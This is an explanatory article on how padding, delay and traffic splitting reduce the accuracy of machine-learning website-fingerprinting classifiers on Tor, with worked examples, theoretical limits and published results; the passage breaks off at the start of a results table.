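# How padding and traffic splitting degrade machine-learning traffic classifiers, and why some classifiers hold up better

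## What traffic classifiers see and how senders can change it

A traffic classifier is a program that infers what an encrypted connection carries without decrypting it. It relies mainly on the number, direction and timing of packets, which encryption leaves visible. Network operators use classifiers to sort traffic and detect malicious software. An eavesdropper can use the same technique to learn which website somebody is visiting, which is called website fingerprinting. Most of the many experiments on website fingerprinting have used Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network.

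Senders who don't want their traffic classified can change its pattern by adding dummy packets, delaying real ones, or splitting a session over several routes. How well this works depends on both the change and the classifier. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam and Juarez (2018) applied one scheme of dummy packets to recorded Tor traffic and retrained several classifiers on the result. The accuracy of their own neural network fell from 98.3% to 90.7%, while that of an older method fell from 95.0% to 16.0%. Much of this difference comes from what each classifier receives as input.

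### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of a message, but anyone on the route can still see the traffic's size, direction and timing (Hayes and Danezis, 2015, *k-fingerprinting*). *Wire Image* (Trammell and Kuehlewind, 2019) defines a packet's wire image as whatever an observer can derive from watching it pass.

How much an observer can learn from encrypted traffic depends on the protocol. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the common ones. HTTPS encrypts the page but not the network addresses, so an observer may not need a classifier to learn which server a user contacts. A virtual private network (VPN) sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the provider, who can then observe what the user does. Tor separates the user's address from the destination, so that no single relay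 learns both. In all three cases, the traffic's timing patterns remain visible. A draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) lists classifiers that work on HTTPS pages, Netflix streams and encrypted domain-name lookups.

The raw material of all these classifiers is the trace, the recorded sequence of packets of one page load or session. Cui and colleagues write it as a list of pairs, each holding a time and a direction, with +1 for a packet that leaves the user's computer and −1 for one that arrives. Here is an invented trace of a very small page load, with times in milliseconds:

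0+, 120−, 130+, 260−, 265−, 270−, 300+, 430−, 435−, 440−

The browser requests a page at 0 ms and gets a short answer at 120 ms. It sends another request at 130 ms and receives three packets about 130 ms later. A last request at 300 ms brings three more. The trace reveals none of the page's text, but the packet counts and gaps depend on how the page is built, so a page with larger images or more scripts would leave a different trace. Runs of packets in one direction are called bursts, and this trace has six, of sizes 1, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Real traces are far longer, often thousands of packets, and vary from visit to visit. *Var-CNN* (Bhat, Lu and colleagues, 2018) attributes some of this variation to changes in page content, different browser versions and fluctuating delays on Tor.

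### Tor and the possible observers

A Tor user's software, the client, builds a route through a guard relay, a middle relay and an exit relay. Layers of encryption hide the destination from the guard and the user's address from the exit. Traffic travels in cells, most of which have a fixed length. The sender fills any unused space in these cells with zeros, according to the Tor Project's *Cells (messages on channels)*. The Tor Project gives the length as 512 bytes before version 4 of the link protocol and 514 bytes from version 4 on.

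An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from packet size. The first attempt to fingerprint Tor relied on packet lengths, and because Tor's cells have a fixed size, it identified the right site out of 775 only 3% of the time, according to Sirinam and Juarez. In 2011 another group reached 55% on the same data by using other features of the traffic, which fixed-size cells had left exposed, and later classifiers passed 90% in separate tests. Cells do not line up exactly with the packets on the wire, so researchers often reconstruct the cells first. Many still call them packets, as Wang does in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, and "packet" covers both below.

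Tor clients keep a small set of guards, the only relays they connect to directly, for a suggested 120 days. The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* explains why they don't choose a new guard for every route. If clients chose both ends of each route at random, someone who controlled a tenth of the relays would hold both ends of one route in a hundred, and would have a 63% chance of holding both ends of at least one of a given user's first hundred routes. The drawback of keeping the same guards is that a dishonest one can watch the same user for months.

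Website-fingerprinting experiments assume an attacker who sits between the user and the guard, or runs the guard, and records traffic without delaying, dropping, altering or decrypting it. According to Sirinam and Juarez, this could be an eavesdropper on the user's own network, that network's administrator, the internet provider, the operator of a larger network between the provider and the guard, or the guard's operator. All of them know the user's address but not the destination.

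A Tor user's internet provider and guard see different things, as Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) explain in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. The provider sees one encrypted connection in which several page loads may overlap. The guard can separate those page loads because it can read the number that marks each circuit (Tor's term for a route), and Tor Browser uses a separate circuit for each site in the address bar. When a client splits its traffic over two guards, a provider that carries all the traffic has the advantage, because each guard sees only its share.

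In papers on website fingerprinting, the classifier is the attack and changing the traffic is the defense, whereas in machine learning generally, the classifier is the target and the attacker is whoever alters its input. In most of machine learning, "adversarial training" is therefore a precaution taken by the defender, but *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase for an attacker's training on disguised traffic. Below, the observer is whoever runs a classifier on traffic they can see but not decrypt, the sender is whoever reshapes the traffic to mislead that classifier, and obfuscation is any such deliberate reshaping. On Tor, the sender is usually the client together with a cooperating relay, because the client can't itself send the dummy packets that travel towards the user.

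### Padding, delay and splitting

The table applies each kind of change to the invented trace. Bold type marks the dummies, which the observer cannot tell from real packets.

| Version | What the observer records | Packets | Last packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0+ 120− 130+ 260− 265− 270− 300+ 430− 435− 440− | 10 | 440 ms |
| Three dummies added | 0+ **60−** 120− 130+ 260− 265− **267+** 270− 300+ **350−** 430− 435− 440− | 13 | 440 ms |
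| Second request held for 100 ms | 0+ 120− 230+ 360− 365− 370− 400+ 530− 535− 540− | 10 | 540 ms |
| Split, seen on path A | 0+ 120− 260− 270− 300+ 435− | 6 | 435 ms |
| Split, seen on path B | 130+ 265− 430− 440− | 4 | 440 ms |

Padding adds packets, or bytes inside packets, that carry no content. In the example, the three dummies split one burst of three into two pieces and lengthen another from three to four. They also move every packet after the first dummy one or more places down the list, which matters a great deal to a classifier that relies on packet position. The padding uses more bandwidth but does not make the page load later. Cui and colleagues define bandwidth overhead as the added volume divided by the original volume, which here is 3 / 10, or 30%.

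The right padding depends on who is observing the traffic. Tor has a special cell for padding a single link, but the cell's header shows its type, so the guard at the other end can recognize and discard it. Dummy cells meant to mislead a guard must look to the guard like ordinary encrypted data. Outside Tor, where packet sizes vary, senders can also pad inside the packet. TLS 1.3, the encryption layer under HTTPS, lets them append zeros to a record to disguise its length. In March 2026 the Linux kernel's own TLS code still lacked this option, according to a proposal that Kicinski (2026) quotes on the kernel mailing list.

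Delaying packets does not change how many there are. Holding the second request for 100 milliseconds pushes back everything that depends on it, so the page finishes at 540 milliseconds instead of 440, a latency overhead of 23%. The order of directions stays the same, so a classifier that ignores time would receive exactly the same input. A delay changes the order when a packet going the other way overtakes the delayed one. For example, if a relay had held the packet at 270 until 310, and the request at 300 had not depended on it, the two would have changed places.

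Traffic splitting sends one session over several paths. An observer on path B records only four of the ten packets and cannot tell that the page load began 130 milliseconds before the first of those four. Splitting adds no dummy data or deliberate delay, but Shen and colleagues say it takes work to build into the network.

Schemes that combine these tools pursue two aims. Some disguise each trace differently, often at random, while others push many traces towards a common shape, which Cui and colleagues describe as mapping many traces to one. If two pages produce identical traces, no classifier can tell them apart, but the smaller page then has to carry as much traffic as the larger.

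These changes to traffic are quite different from the best-known way of fooling a classifier, which is to change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Shen and colleagues observe that, because no person looks at a trace, the sender can add far more disturbance than an image would allow, up to what users will tolerate in extra data and waiting time. The altered traffic doesn't need to look like natural web traffic either, unless the observer's software flags anything unusual. Inserting a packet also shifts every packet after it, whereas the usual changes to an image leave each pixel in place.

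Changing traffic to fool a classifier involves constraints that changing an image does not. The real data must arrive complete, each packet's direction is fixed, and a reply cannot precede its request. The main constraint is that the sender usually has to act live, deciding what to do with each packet before the rest of the page has arrived, and cannot take back what has already been sent. A perturbation calculated from a complete trace may therefore work well in simulation but be impossible to send. Shen and colleagues rule out live use of schemes that need to know the coming traffic in advance.

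Traffic experiments also differ from image experiments in when the classifier is trained. In the standard image experiment, the model is trained before someone alters the input. Website-fingerprinting researchers usually let the observer learn the obfuscation scheme, run it on sample traffic and train on the output. Obfuscation that works only against a classifier that hasn't been trained on it therefore scores poorly. To score well, it has to remove information or hide it well enough that training does not recover it.

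### The classifiers and their inputs

Five classifiers appear throughout the literature. Each name refers to a learning method and a representation, which is the form in which the classifier receives the trace. The table shows what each classifier would receive for the invented trace.

| Classifier | Input | For the invented trace |
|---|---|---|
| k-FP (2015) | Hand-made statistics | 3 outgoing, 7 incoming, 30% outgoing, and so on |
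| Deep Fingerprinting, DF (2018) | Direction sequence | +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, then zeros |
| Var-CNN (2018) | Directions, gaps between packets, and totals | The same signs; gaps of 120, 10, 130, 5, 5, 30, 130, 5, 5 ms; 10 packets in 440 ms |
| Tik-Tok (2019) | Time multiplied by direction | 0, −120, +130, −260, −265, −270, +300, −430, −435, −440 |
| Robust Fingerprinting, RF (2023) | Packet counts per time slot | With slots of 100 ms: outgoing 1, 1, 0, 1, 0; incoming 0, 1, 3, 0, 3 |

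k-FP, the work of Hayes and Danezis, feeds its statistics to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. The trees do not vote on the answer directly in the open-world version. Each one sorts the trace into one of its end points, and the list of end points serves as the fingerprint. The program raises an alarm only if the k most similar fingerprints in its training data all belong to the same site. When the two researchers ranked their features, plain counts of packets proved more informative than packet order or the gaps between packets.

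Instead of the statistics, DF uses a convolutional neural network, a design from image recognition, to learn patterns directly from the direction sequence. Sirinam and Juarez cut longer traces to 5,000 cells and filled shorter ones with zeros to reach that length. Only 8,121 of their 95,000 traces needed cutting. Incoming packets are represented as negative numbers, which a common component of such networks turns into zero, so they replaced that component at the first step to keep the incoming packets in the data.

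Var-CNN and Tik-Tok use the packet timing that DF discards. Bhat and colleagues, who designed Var-CNN, argued that an early packet can affect the rest of the trace, and they widened the stretch of trace that each unit of their network covers. *Tik-Tok* (Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues, 2019) kept DF's network and changed only the input. Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed timing as too noisy because bandwidth varies between Tor circuits. *Tik-Tok* found it modestly useful on ordinary traffic and more useful when the sender had padded bursts without changing packet timing. RF, by Shen and colleagues, counts packets in short, fixed time slots in a Traffic Aggregation Matrix (TAM), so it records timing only coarsely.

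These designs are old for machine learning, but researchers still test against them. Shadbeh and colleagues found in 2026 that DF coped best when the training and test traffic came from different networks, and that RF coped best as websites changed over time. *Local Order Matters* (November 2026) still encodes traces as +1, −1 and filler zeros and uses 95 sites. The leading classifiers have little room left to improve on traffic without obfuscation, and their accuracy differs far more on obfuscated traffic. Cui and colleagues cite two newer classifiers with more than 99% accuracy on traffic without obfuscation.

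### Measuring a classifier

In a closed-world test, the user visits only sites on which the observer has trained the classifier. Accuracy is the share of traces the classifier labels correctly. With 95 equally represented sites, random guessing is right about 1% of the time, so an observer whose accuracy falls from 98% to 50% still learns a lot about which sites the user visits. The closed world is unrealistic, but researchers use it because it allows clean comparisons of classifiers and obfuscations. Nearly all of these researchers also train and test only on home pages, even though they describe the task as identifying websites.

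In an open-world test the user may visit anything. The observer cares about a list of monitored sites and has seen examples of only a few of the rest, so the classifier must also recognize when a trace belongs to none of the monitored ones. Three rates describe the result:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of monitored visits that receive the right label.
- The wrong-positive rate (WPR) is the share of monitored visits that receive the label of another monitored site.
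- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmonitored visits that the classifier flags as monitored.

Papers define recall and false positives differently, which can make their results misleading to compare. Bhat and colleagues report one recall that accepts any monitored label and another that requires the correct one. Some researchers have counted wrong positives, where a monitored site is given another monitored site's label, as false positives.

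Even with clean definitions the three rates do not tell the observer how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on how rarely people visit the monitored sites. Wang builds this into a measure called r-precision, where r is the number of unmonitored visits for every monitored one. For each monitored visit the classifier produces on average TPR correct alarms and WPR alarms with the wrong label, while the r unmonitored visits add r × FPR false ones. The share of alarms that are right is then

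r-precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

A classifier with a recall of 0.95, a false-positive rate of 0.005 and no wrong labels has an r-precision of 0.95 at r = 10 but only 0.16 at r = 1000. At r = 10, 1,000 monitored visits come with 10,000 others, and the classifier raises 950 correct alarms and 50 false ones. At r = 1000, the same 1,000 visits come with a million others, so false alarms rise to 5,000 while correct ones stay at 950. To get back to 0.95, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.00005, a hundred times lower. Wrong labels matter only when r is small. A WPR of 0.03 would lower r-precision to 0.92 at r = 10 and leave it at 0.16 at r = 1000.

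Earlier researchers often computed precision from the raw counts in their test data, where monitored and unmonitored visits were about equally common, so in effect they assumed that half of a user's visits were to monitored pages. An r of 1000 is not extreme, since it describes a user who has one chance in 100,000 of visiting each of 100 monitored pages. At that r, the best earlier classifiers reached an r-precision of only 0.14 on traces that Wang collected in 2019. Wang raised the figure to at least 0.86 by having classifiers reject doubtful alarms, which lowered recall. Wang thinks this is worthwhile for an observer, because people return to the same sites and a classifier that misses most visits may still catch one of them.

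High values of r are also hard to test. With 80,000 unmonitored visits, a false-positive rate of 0.00005 means four false alarms, and one or two more would change the result considerably. Wang gives only a lower bound in such cases. For a classifier with a recall of 0.45 and four false alarms, the formula gives 0.9 at r = 1000, but Wang would report "at least 0.76".

Information leakage is the number of bits by which knowing a feature of the trace reduces uncertainty about which site the user visited. It can be calculated without training a classifier on the feature. Identifying one of 95 equally likely sites takes about 6.6 bits, so a feature that leaks 3 bits narrows the field to roughly 12 sites. The leakages of different features can't simply be added, because two features may reveal the same information. Shen and colleagues used this measure to choose RF's input. They looked for features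 that leaked almost as much after padding as before, and packet counts per second were among them.

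## Theory: how much padding can hide from any classifier

A classifier can lose accuracy on padded traffic for two reasons. The padding may have removed the information that distinguished the sites, in which case no other classifier would do better, or the information may still be in the trace but the classifier fails to use it. Accuracy alone doesn't show which has happened, and a later classifier could use any information that remains.

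Testing a defence against only one classifier can be misleading. Walkie-Talkie pads pairs of pages until their direction sequences match, so a classifier that receives only directions can do no better than guess between the two pages. DF, which receives only directions, scored 49.7%. *DeepSE-WF* (Veicht, Renggli and Barradas, 2022) contrasts this with the 97% reached by Tik-Tok, which adds packet times to DF's input. The padding had removed the information in the directions but left plenty in the timing.

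### Leakage and Bayes error

Information leakage has the formula

I(F;C) = H(C) − H(C|F)

where C is the site and F is whatever the classifier receives. H(C) is the observer's uncertainty before seeing any traffic, which is log₂ n bits for n equally likely sites. H(C|F) is the average uncertainty left after seeing F. If F always identifies the site, nothing is left and the leakage equals H(C). If F looks the same for every site, the leakage is zero.

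Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on given data. In symbols it is

R* = 1 − E[max P(c|F)]

that is, one minus the average probability of the likeliest site c given F. An ideal classifier would know exactly how often each site produces each trace and always name the likeliest. As Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, stresses, this limit comes from the traffic, and even unlimited computing power would not lower it.

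Both quantities depend on F. Summarizing a trace, for instance by counting its packets and discarding their times, cannot lower the Bayes error or raise the leakage. A limit calculated from a set of features therefore applies only to classifiers that use those features. Such a limit is still broader than a certificate for one trained model, which applies only to that model.

### Two sites, padded in different ways

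Suppose sites A and B are equally likely, A always sends 1,000 cells and B always sends 1,300, and nothing else distinguishes them. Without padding, the total always identifies the site.

Now the sender adds a random number of dummies to each visit, anywhere from 0 to 999 with equal probability. A's totals run from 1,000 to 1,999 and B's from 1,300 to 2,299. A total below 1,300 can only be A, and a total above 1,999 can only be B. Each site produces one of these totals on 30% of its visits. On the other 70%, the total is equally likely to come from either site, so the observer can only guess. The best possible accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, so the Bayes error is 35%. The leakage is 0.3 bits, because the observer learns the full one bit on 30% of visits and nothing on the rest.

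The random padding is different on each visit, so every visit gives the observer another chance to see a total that reveals the site. If the observer sees five visits and knows they are all to the same site, one revealing total is enough to identify it. The probability that none of the five totals is revealing is 0.7⁵, about 17%, and in that case the observer guesses. The best accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or about 92%.

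Padding both sites to exactly 2,000 cells keeps the observer's accuracy at 50%, no matter how many visits they see. It uses more bandwidth, since the sender adds an average of 850 dummy cells to pages that average 1,150 cells.

| Padding | Best accuracy, one visit | Best accuracy, five visits | Leakage, one visit | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 0% |
| 0 to 999 random dummies | 65% | 92% | 0.3 bits | 43% |
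| Both to 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 74% |
| Both to 1,300 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 13% |
| Up to the next multiple of 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 30% |

Padding both sites to 1,300 hides the difference with by far the least extra data, but the sender has to know both sizes beforehand. Rounding up to a fixed multiple doesn't require this. Multiples of 2,000 work here, but with multiples of 1,000, site A stays at 1,000 while B goes up to 2,000, so the sender transmits 30% more data and gains no protection.

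Two schemes with the same Bayes error can also leak different amounts of information. Suppose another scheme makes every trace equally revealing, with each pointing to the right one of the two sites with probability 65%. The Bayes error is again 35%, but the leakage is only 0.07 bits, and the best possible accuracy after five visits is 76%, compared with 92% under the previous scheme.

### Estimating the limits from recorded traffic

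Nobody knows the true probabilities for real websites, so researchers estimate both quantities from recorded traces. Li, Guo and Hopper (2017), in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*, estimate leakage from 3,043 features that earlier classifiers used. For each site, they estimate how often each value of a feature occurs by placing a small bump at every recorded value and adding the bumps into a smooth curve. They then draw 5,000 random samples from these curves, calculate how probable each site is given each sample, and average the remaining uncertainty.

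The number of traces needed to model features together grows exponentially with the number of features, so Li and colleagues drop near-duplicates and keep the 100 most informative. They sort these into groups of related features and treat the groups as independent once the site is known. This assumption can raise the leakage estimate, because two groups that share the same noise count as separate evidence. Missing features lower the estimate, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true leakage.

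Li and colleagues mainly argue that low accuracy does not imply low leakage. For n equally likely sites and a classifier with accuracy α, the information in the classifier's guesses can vary by up to (1 − α) log₂(n − 1) bits. With 100 sites and 5% accuracy, it can be anything from 0.06 to 6.36 bits. It is lowest when the wrong guesses are spread evenly over all the other sites, and highest when the classifier mistakes each site for one particular other site. In the highest case, an observer who knows the pattern of mistakes has only two candidates left. Li and colleagues suggest checking for leakage by giving the classifier several guesses and seeing whether the right site is among them.

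They tested their method on WTF-PAD, which fills gaps in the traffic with dummy packets. The best accuracy against it in earlier tests was 26%, and their own classifier reached 34% on 94 sites. However, they estimated that the traffic still leaked about 6.4 of a possible 6.6 bits, which is nearly all the information. DF's 90.7% accuracy against WTF-PAD supports that estimate.

Cherubin estimates the Bayes error instead, using the simplest of classifiers, which gives each trace the label of the most similar trace in the training data. With unlimited data, the error of this nearest-neighbor classifier, R_NN, is at most about twice the Bayes error. Turning the exact inequality around gives a floor:

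R* ≥ (n − 1)/n × [1 − √(1 − n × R_NN/(n − 1))]

For the randomly padded sites above, R_NN would be 0.35, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.23. This correctly rules out accuracy above 77%, although the true limit is 65%.

With limited data the formula can err in the other direction and put the floor above the true Bayes error, because the nearest-neighbor error usually starts too high and falls as traces accumulate. Long inputs make this much worse. Veicht and colleagues cite a convergence result in which one part of the excess error shrinks as (k/m)^(1/D), where k is the number of neighbors consulted, m the number of traces and D the length of the input. If D is 5,000, a hundred times as many traces reduce that part by less than 0.1%. When Cherubin used whole packet sequences instead of features, the estimated floors were higher than those calculated from features, which is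 impossible if both are right. No one can prove in general how quickly such estimates converge, so Cherubin checked by experiment that each floor stayed below the error of a classifier using the same features.

Cherubin compared five generations of hand-made features on 100 pages with 90 traces each. Against Tamaraw, a constant-rate scheme described below, the error floor stayed between 69% and 70% for all feature sets from 2012 onwards. Against WTF-PAD, it fell with each new set, from 69.8% to 48.6%. Cherubin thought that features were becoming harder to improve. A year later, DF showed that this was too pessimistic about classifiers against WTF-PAD, though on different recordings.

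Veicht and colleagues conclude that hand-made features make obfuscation look safer than it is. In their tests, Tik-Tok's error was well below the lower bound that Cherubin's method computed from such features, for every scheme except those that send at a constant rate. They instead train neural networks like DF and Tik-Tok on part of the obfuscated traces, then use the learned features to run nearest-neighbor estimators of Bayes error and leakage on the rest. They keep the estimates that show the least protection.

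Li and colleagues rejected nearest-neighbor estimates of leakage because the best-known version gave only about 2 bits for 100 sites, far less than classifiers had already extracted. That version cannot handle a categorical variable such as a site's name. Veicht and colleagues avoid this problem by using a version designed for a mixture of categories and numbers, but their estimates still depend on what the networks learned. A new representation, such as RF's packet counts, can lower the estimated Bayes error again.

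### Sending at a constant rate

Padding often hides coarse features least well. *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) tested nine known countermeasures, including ones like those in the TLS, SSH and IPsec standards, and found that simple classifiers using coarse features such as total time and bandwidth could defeat them all. Even when every packet is the same size, a large page needs more packets. On Tor traffic without padding, Li and colleagues found that the most informative single feature was the rounded number of outgoing packets, which leaked 3.45 of a possible 6.64 bits.

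Dyer and colleagues proposed BuFLO to hide such features. It sends packets of one size at fixed intervals in both directions and inserts a dummy whenever there is no real data. In the stronger setting, it sends a 1,500-byte packet every 20 milliseconds for at least 10 seconds. Every page that finishes within 10 seconds looks the same, but for a longer page, BuFLO keeps sending until the page finishes, so the duration reveals the page's size.

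Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, fixed this with Tamaraw. It also sends packets at constant rates, but more slowly for outgoing traffic, since browsers send less than they receive. In one setting, it sent an outgoing packet every 40 milliseconds and an incoming one every 12. Tamaraw pads the number of packets in each direction up to the next multiple of a number L, instead of imposing a minimum duration, so the observer learns only the two padded totals.

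When padding rounds two pages up to the same sizes, their traffic is identical, and no classifier can tell them apart, whatever its design, training data or computing power. If s equally likely pages share a pattern, a classifier can identify them correctly at most 1/s of the time. Each group therefore yields at most one correct identification on average, so the highest possible accuracy is the number of groups divided by the number of pages. On 800 popular sites, with about 130% extra data, Tamaraw left 18 groups, capping accuracy at 18/800, or 2.25%. With the same amount of extra data, BuFLO left 553 groups, capping accuracy at 69%.

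Li and colleagues found a similar difference that accuracy did not show. Their classifier was about equally accurate against one setting of BuFLO (9.4%) and one of Tamaraw (9.7%), but BuFLO leaked an estimated 5.6 bits and Tamaraw 3.3. This amounts to narrowing 94 sites down to about 2 with BuFLO and about 10 with Tamaraw.

The argument from identical traffic is exact, but the cap has to be calculated from recorded pages. Cai and colleagues loaded each page once, so every page had a single size. Real pages vary, and an observer can learn more from repeated visits to a page that changes groups between visits, much as with random padding. When Cherubin applied the calculation to 90 loads of each page, it gave a minimum error of 91% for any classifier, yet an existing classifier had an error of 86.6%. Cherubin suspects noise in the recordings.

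The cap is also an average over pages. The observer always recognizes a page that is much larger than all the others, because it is alone in its group. When Cherubin tested one monitored page at a time, the lower bound on the observer's error for the most exposed page never exceeded 2.9% under any scheme.

In tests by Cai and colleagues, Tamaraw at the setting above added 123% more data and made pages take about four times as long to load. They also calculated the least extra data that any scheme could use for a given level of security, by sorting pages by size, cutting the list into groups and padding each page to the largest in its group. Tamaraw with 199% extra data used 31 times the minimum for its level of security. BuFLO, which gave weaker protection with the same overhead, used 1,965 times the minimum for its level. Cai and colleagues took the low minimum as a sign that very efficient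 schemes might be possible. The minimum is probably too optimistic a target, because it assumes that the sender knows every page's size in advance and that the observer looks only at the total.

### Anonymity sets and Adaptive Tamaraw

A sender who knows the pages in advance can group similar ones into anonymity sets, whose members all produce the same traffic. In *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2014) proposed sending every page in a set as one common sequence, long enough to contain the packets of each page in order. Because similar pages need little padding to match, this can add less overhead than sending all traffic at one rate. But it doesn't protect pages outside these sets, and users visit far more pages than anyone can record.

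Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, combine the two approaches in Adaptive Tamaraw. The preparation takes place offline:

1. They convert recorded traces to a TAM and cluster each page's traces into at most six recurring patterns, since one page can load in several different ways.
2. They collect patterns from different pages into anonymity sets of at least k patterns. At each step they add the pattern that leaves an ideal observer with the lowest accuracy, which favors patterns from new pages.
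3. For each set they look for sending rates that cost less than the general ones.

When a page starts loading, its set is unknown, so the sender begins with the general Tamaraw rates. At fixed checkpoints, a neural network predicts the page from the traffic so far, and a small k-FP classifier predicts the pattern. The page and the pattern together determine the set. Each set has one checkpoint, the earliest at which the classifiers reach 90% of their accuracy on complete traces. If the predicted set is assigned to the current checkpoint, the sender switches to that set's rates for the rest of the page.

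An observer can see the switch. Its timing and the new rates identified the set 96% of the time in tests, and the paper's guarantee assumes that the observer knows the set. The only other information available to the observer is the trace's total length. The observer's best strategy is to guess the most common page among the set's traces of that length. Suppose 60 of a set's 100 traces have one length, and 30 of those 60 come from the same page. The other 40 have another length and are evenly divided among four pages. The observer's accuracy is then at most 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 40%. Averaging this limit over all sets gives the overall limit for any classifier.

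The theorem's proof assumes that every trace switches to the rates of its own set. In tests of the running system, 81% did, 10% never switched and 9% switched to the wrong set. Khajavi and Wang argue that such errors only add confusion, but their evidence for this is experimental. They simulated an observer who uses the time of the switch, and that observer stayed below the limit in all 33 settings they tried.

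The savings depend on how much protection the sender gives up. With L = 1,000 and k = 2, average extra data fell from 258% to 223% and extra loading time from 199% to 135%. Khajavi and Wang add these two reductions to get their headline saving of 99 percentage points, but k = 2 means small sets and a loose limit on the classifier's accuracy. With L = 100, that limit is about 75% at k = 2 and 45% at k = 7. At k = 7, the saving is 14 percentage points of data and 9 of loading time. Switching earlier saves more but also helps the observer.

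Adaptive Tamaraw's savings nearly disappear for pages outside its training data. When Khajavi and Wang allowed at most 10% extra loading time, ordinary Tamaraw needed 279% extra data. Adaptive Tamaraw needed 227% for pages it had trained on and 277% for new ones. It still protected the new pages, which the older anonymity sets could not do.

### How close real classifiers come to the limit

A limit that applies to every classifier does not show which one will come closest to it. Khajavi and Wang trained four classifiers on traffic obfuscated with Adaptive Tamaraw at k = 7 and L = 100, using four randomly chosen pairs of general sending rates. LASERBEAK is a newer neural network that combines several representations of the trace.

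| Rates | Limit on accuracy | RF | k-FP | LASERBEAK | Tik-Tok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 41% | 39% | 31% | 31% | 20% |
| Second pair | 43% | 38% | 33% | 32% | 21% |
| Third pair | 42% | 40% | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Fourth pair | 35% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 15% |

RF came within 2 to 5 points of the limit, while Tik-Tok reached only about half of it. k-FP, from 2015, did about as well as LASERBEAK. The theorem does not predict this order. Testing only Tik-Tok would have made the scheme look about twice as good as it is. The strongest published result against ordinary Tamaraw is LASERBEAK's 25%, so the adaptive version's lower overhead probably comes with a real loss of protection, although the settings may differ.

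Theory also doesn't show how much training data a classifier needs. In the two-site example, an observer who knows the total can reach the best single-visit accuracy with any cutoff between 1,300 and 2,000, and a handful of traces would be enough to find one. With real traces, the classifier must first learn which summary of the packets matters. Khajavi and Wang had about 800 training traces per site, but their theorem would give the same limit for an observer with only 50.

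## Simulated padding: how far accuracy falls after retraining

Schemes with lower overhead than Tamaraw usually leave some differences between sites, with no proven limit on what a classifier can learn from them. Researchers therefore estimate the protection by experiment, usually in simulation.

The standard experiment starts from recordings of ordinary Tor traffic. In 2023, Shen and colleagues used the recordings on which Sirinam and Juarez had tested DF, with 1,000 traces from each of 95 sites. They ran each scheme's simulator on these traces. The simulator is a script that inserts dummy packets into a trace, changes the timestamps of any real packets the scheme delays, and writes out what the observer would have recorded. They then retrained every classifier on nine tenths of the obfuscated traces and tested it on the remaining tenth, doing this ten times with a different tenth held back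 each time.

Retraining is realistic because anyone can install the sender's software and record the traffic it produces. In *SoK* (short for systematization of knowledge), published in 2023, Mathews, Holland and colleagues showed that a test can mislead when the training traffic doesn't match the test traffic. A scheme called DFD lengthens every burst by a random percentage, and its designers had reported classifier accuracy below 15%. But they had trained the classifier on bursts lengthened by one fixed percentage and tested it on bursts lengthened by varying ones. Mathews and colleagues trained the Tik-Tok classifier on the varying percentages and reached 94% accuracy. Tik-Tok also benefited from using packet times, which DFD doesn't hide.

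### How four schemes choose dummies and delays

*Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) presents WTF-PAD, which is designed to hide unusual gaps between packets. The sender draws a random waiting time and sends a dummy packet if no real one comes before that time runs out. A long gap that might identify a page then looks like several ordinary ones. WTF-PAD never delays real packets. The paper reports that WTF-PAD cut the accuracy of the best classifier of the time from 91% to 20% with less than 60% extra data.

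FRONT, proposed in 2020, concentrates its dummy packets near the start of the trace, where Gong and Wang found the most useful features. For each page load, the client and the cooperating relay independently choose a random number of dummies and a random time w, typically between 1 and 14 seconds. The dummies' sending times follow a Rayleigh distribution, which rises from zero to a peak at w and then tails off. About 39% of the dummies fall before w and 86% before 2w. If w is 5 seconds and the page finishes after 10, the sender cancels the remaining 14%, because FRONT sends nothing after the last real packet. The random choices change with each page load, so two visits to the same page receive different amounts of padding in different places.

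Walkie-Talkie also changes how the browser loads a page. The browser holds new requests until all outstanding replies have arrived, so outgoing and incoming bursts alternate. The sender then pads each burst to match the larger of the corresponding bursts in two paired pages. Suppose one page has bursts of 2, 10, 1 and 4 packets and the other has bursts of 1 and 14. Both become 2, 14, 1 and 4, which takes four dummy packets for the first page and six for the second. The sender needs a database of burst sizes to do this, and holding requests makes pages load more slowly.

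RegulaTor, by Holland (2020), reshapes the surges in which most of a page's cells arrive. *State Machine Frameworks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2023) sets out the relay's procedure:

1. The relay starts a surge at a rate of R cells per second. After t seconds, the target rate is R × Dᵗ, where D is below 1. If R were 200 and D were 0.9, the target would fall to 118 cells per second after 5 seconds and 70 after 10.
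2. If there are too few real cells to meet the target, the relay adds dummies. If there are too many, the extra cells wait in a queue.
3. If the queue grows past a threshold, a new surge begins at the full rate R.
4. Each page load has a random budget of dummies. Once the relay has spent it, it only slows down cells that arrive too fast.

The client sends at a fixed fraction of the relay's rate, so the outgoing traffic reveals little that the incoming traffic doesn't.

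### The 2023 comparison

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Shen and colleagues measured in 2023.

| | No obfuscation | WTF-PAD | FRONT | Walkie-Talkie | RegulaTor | Tamaraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
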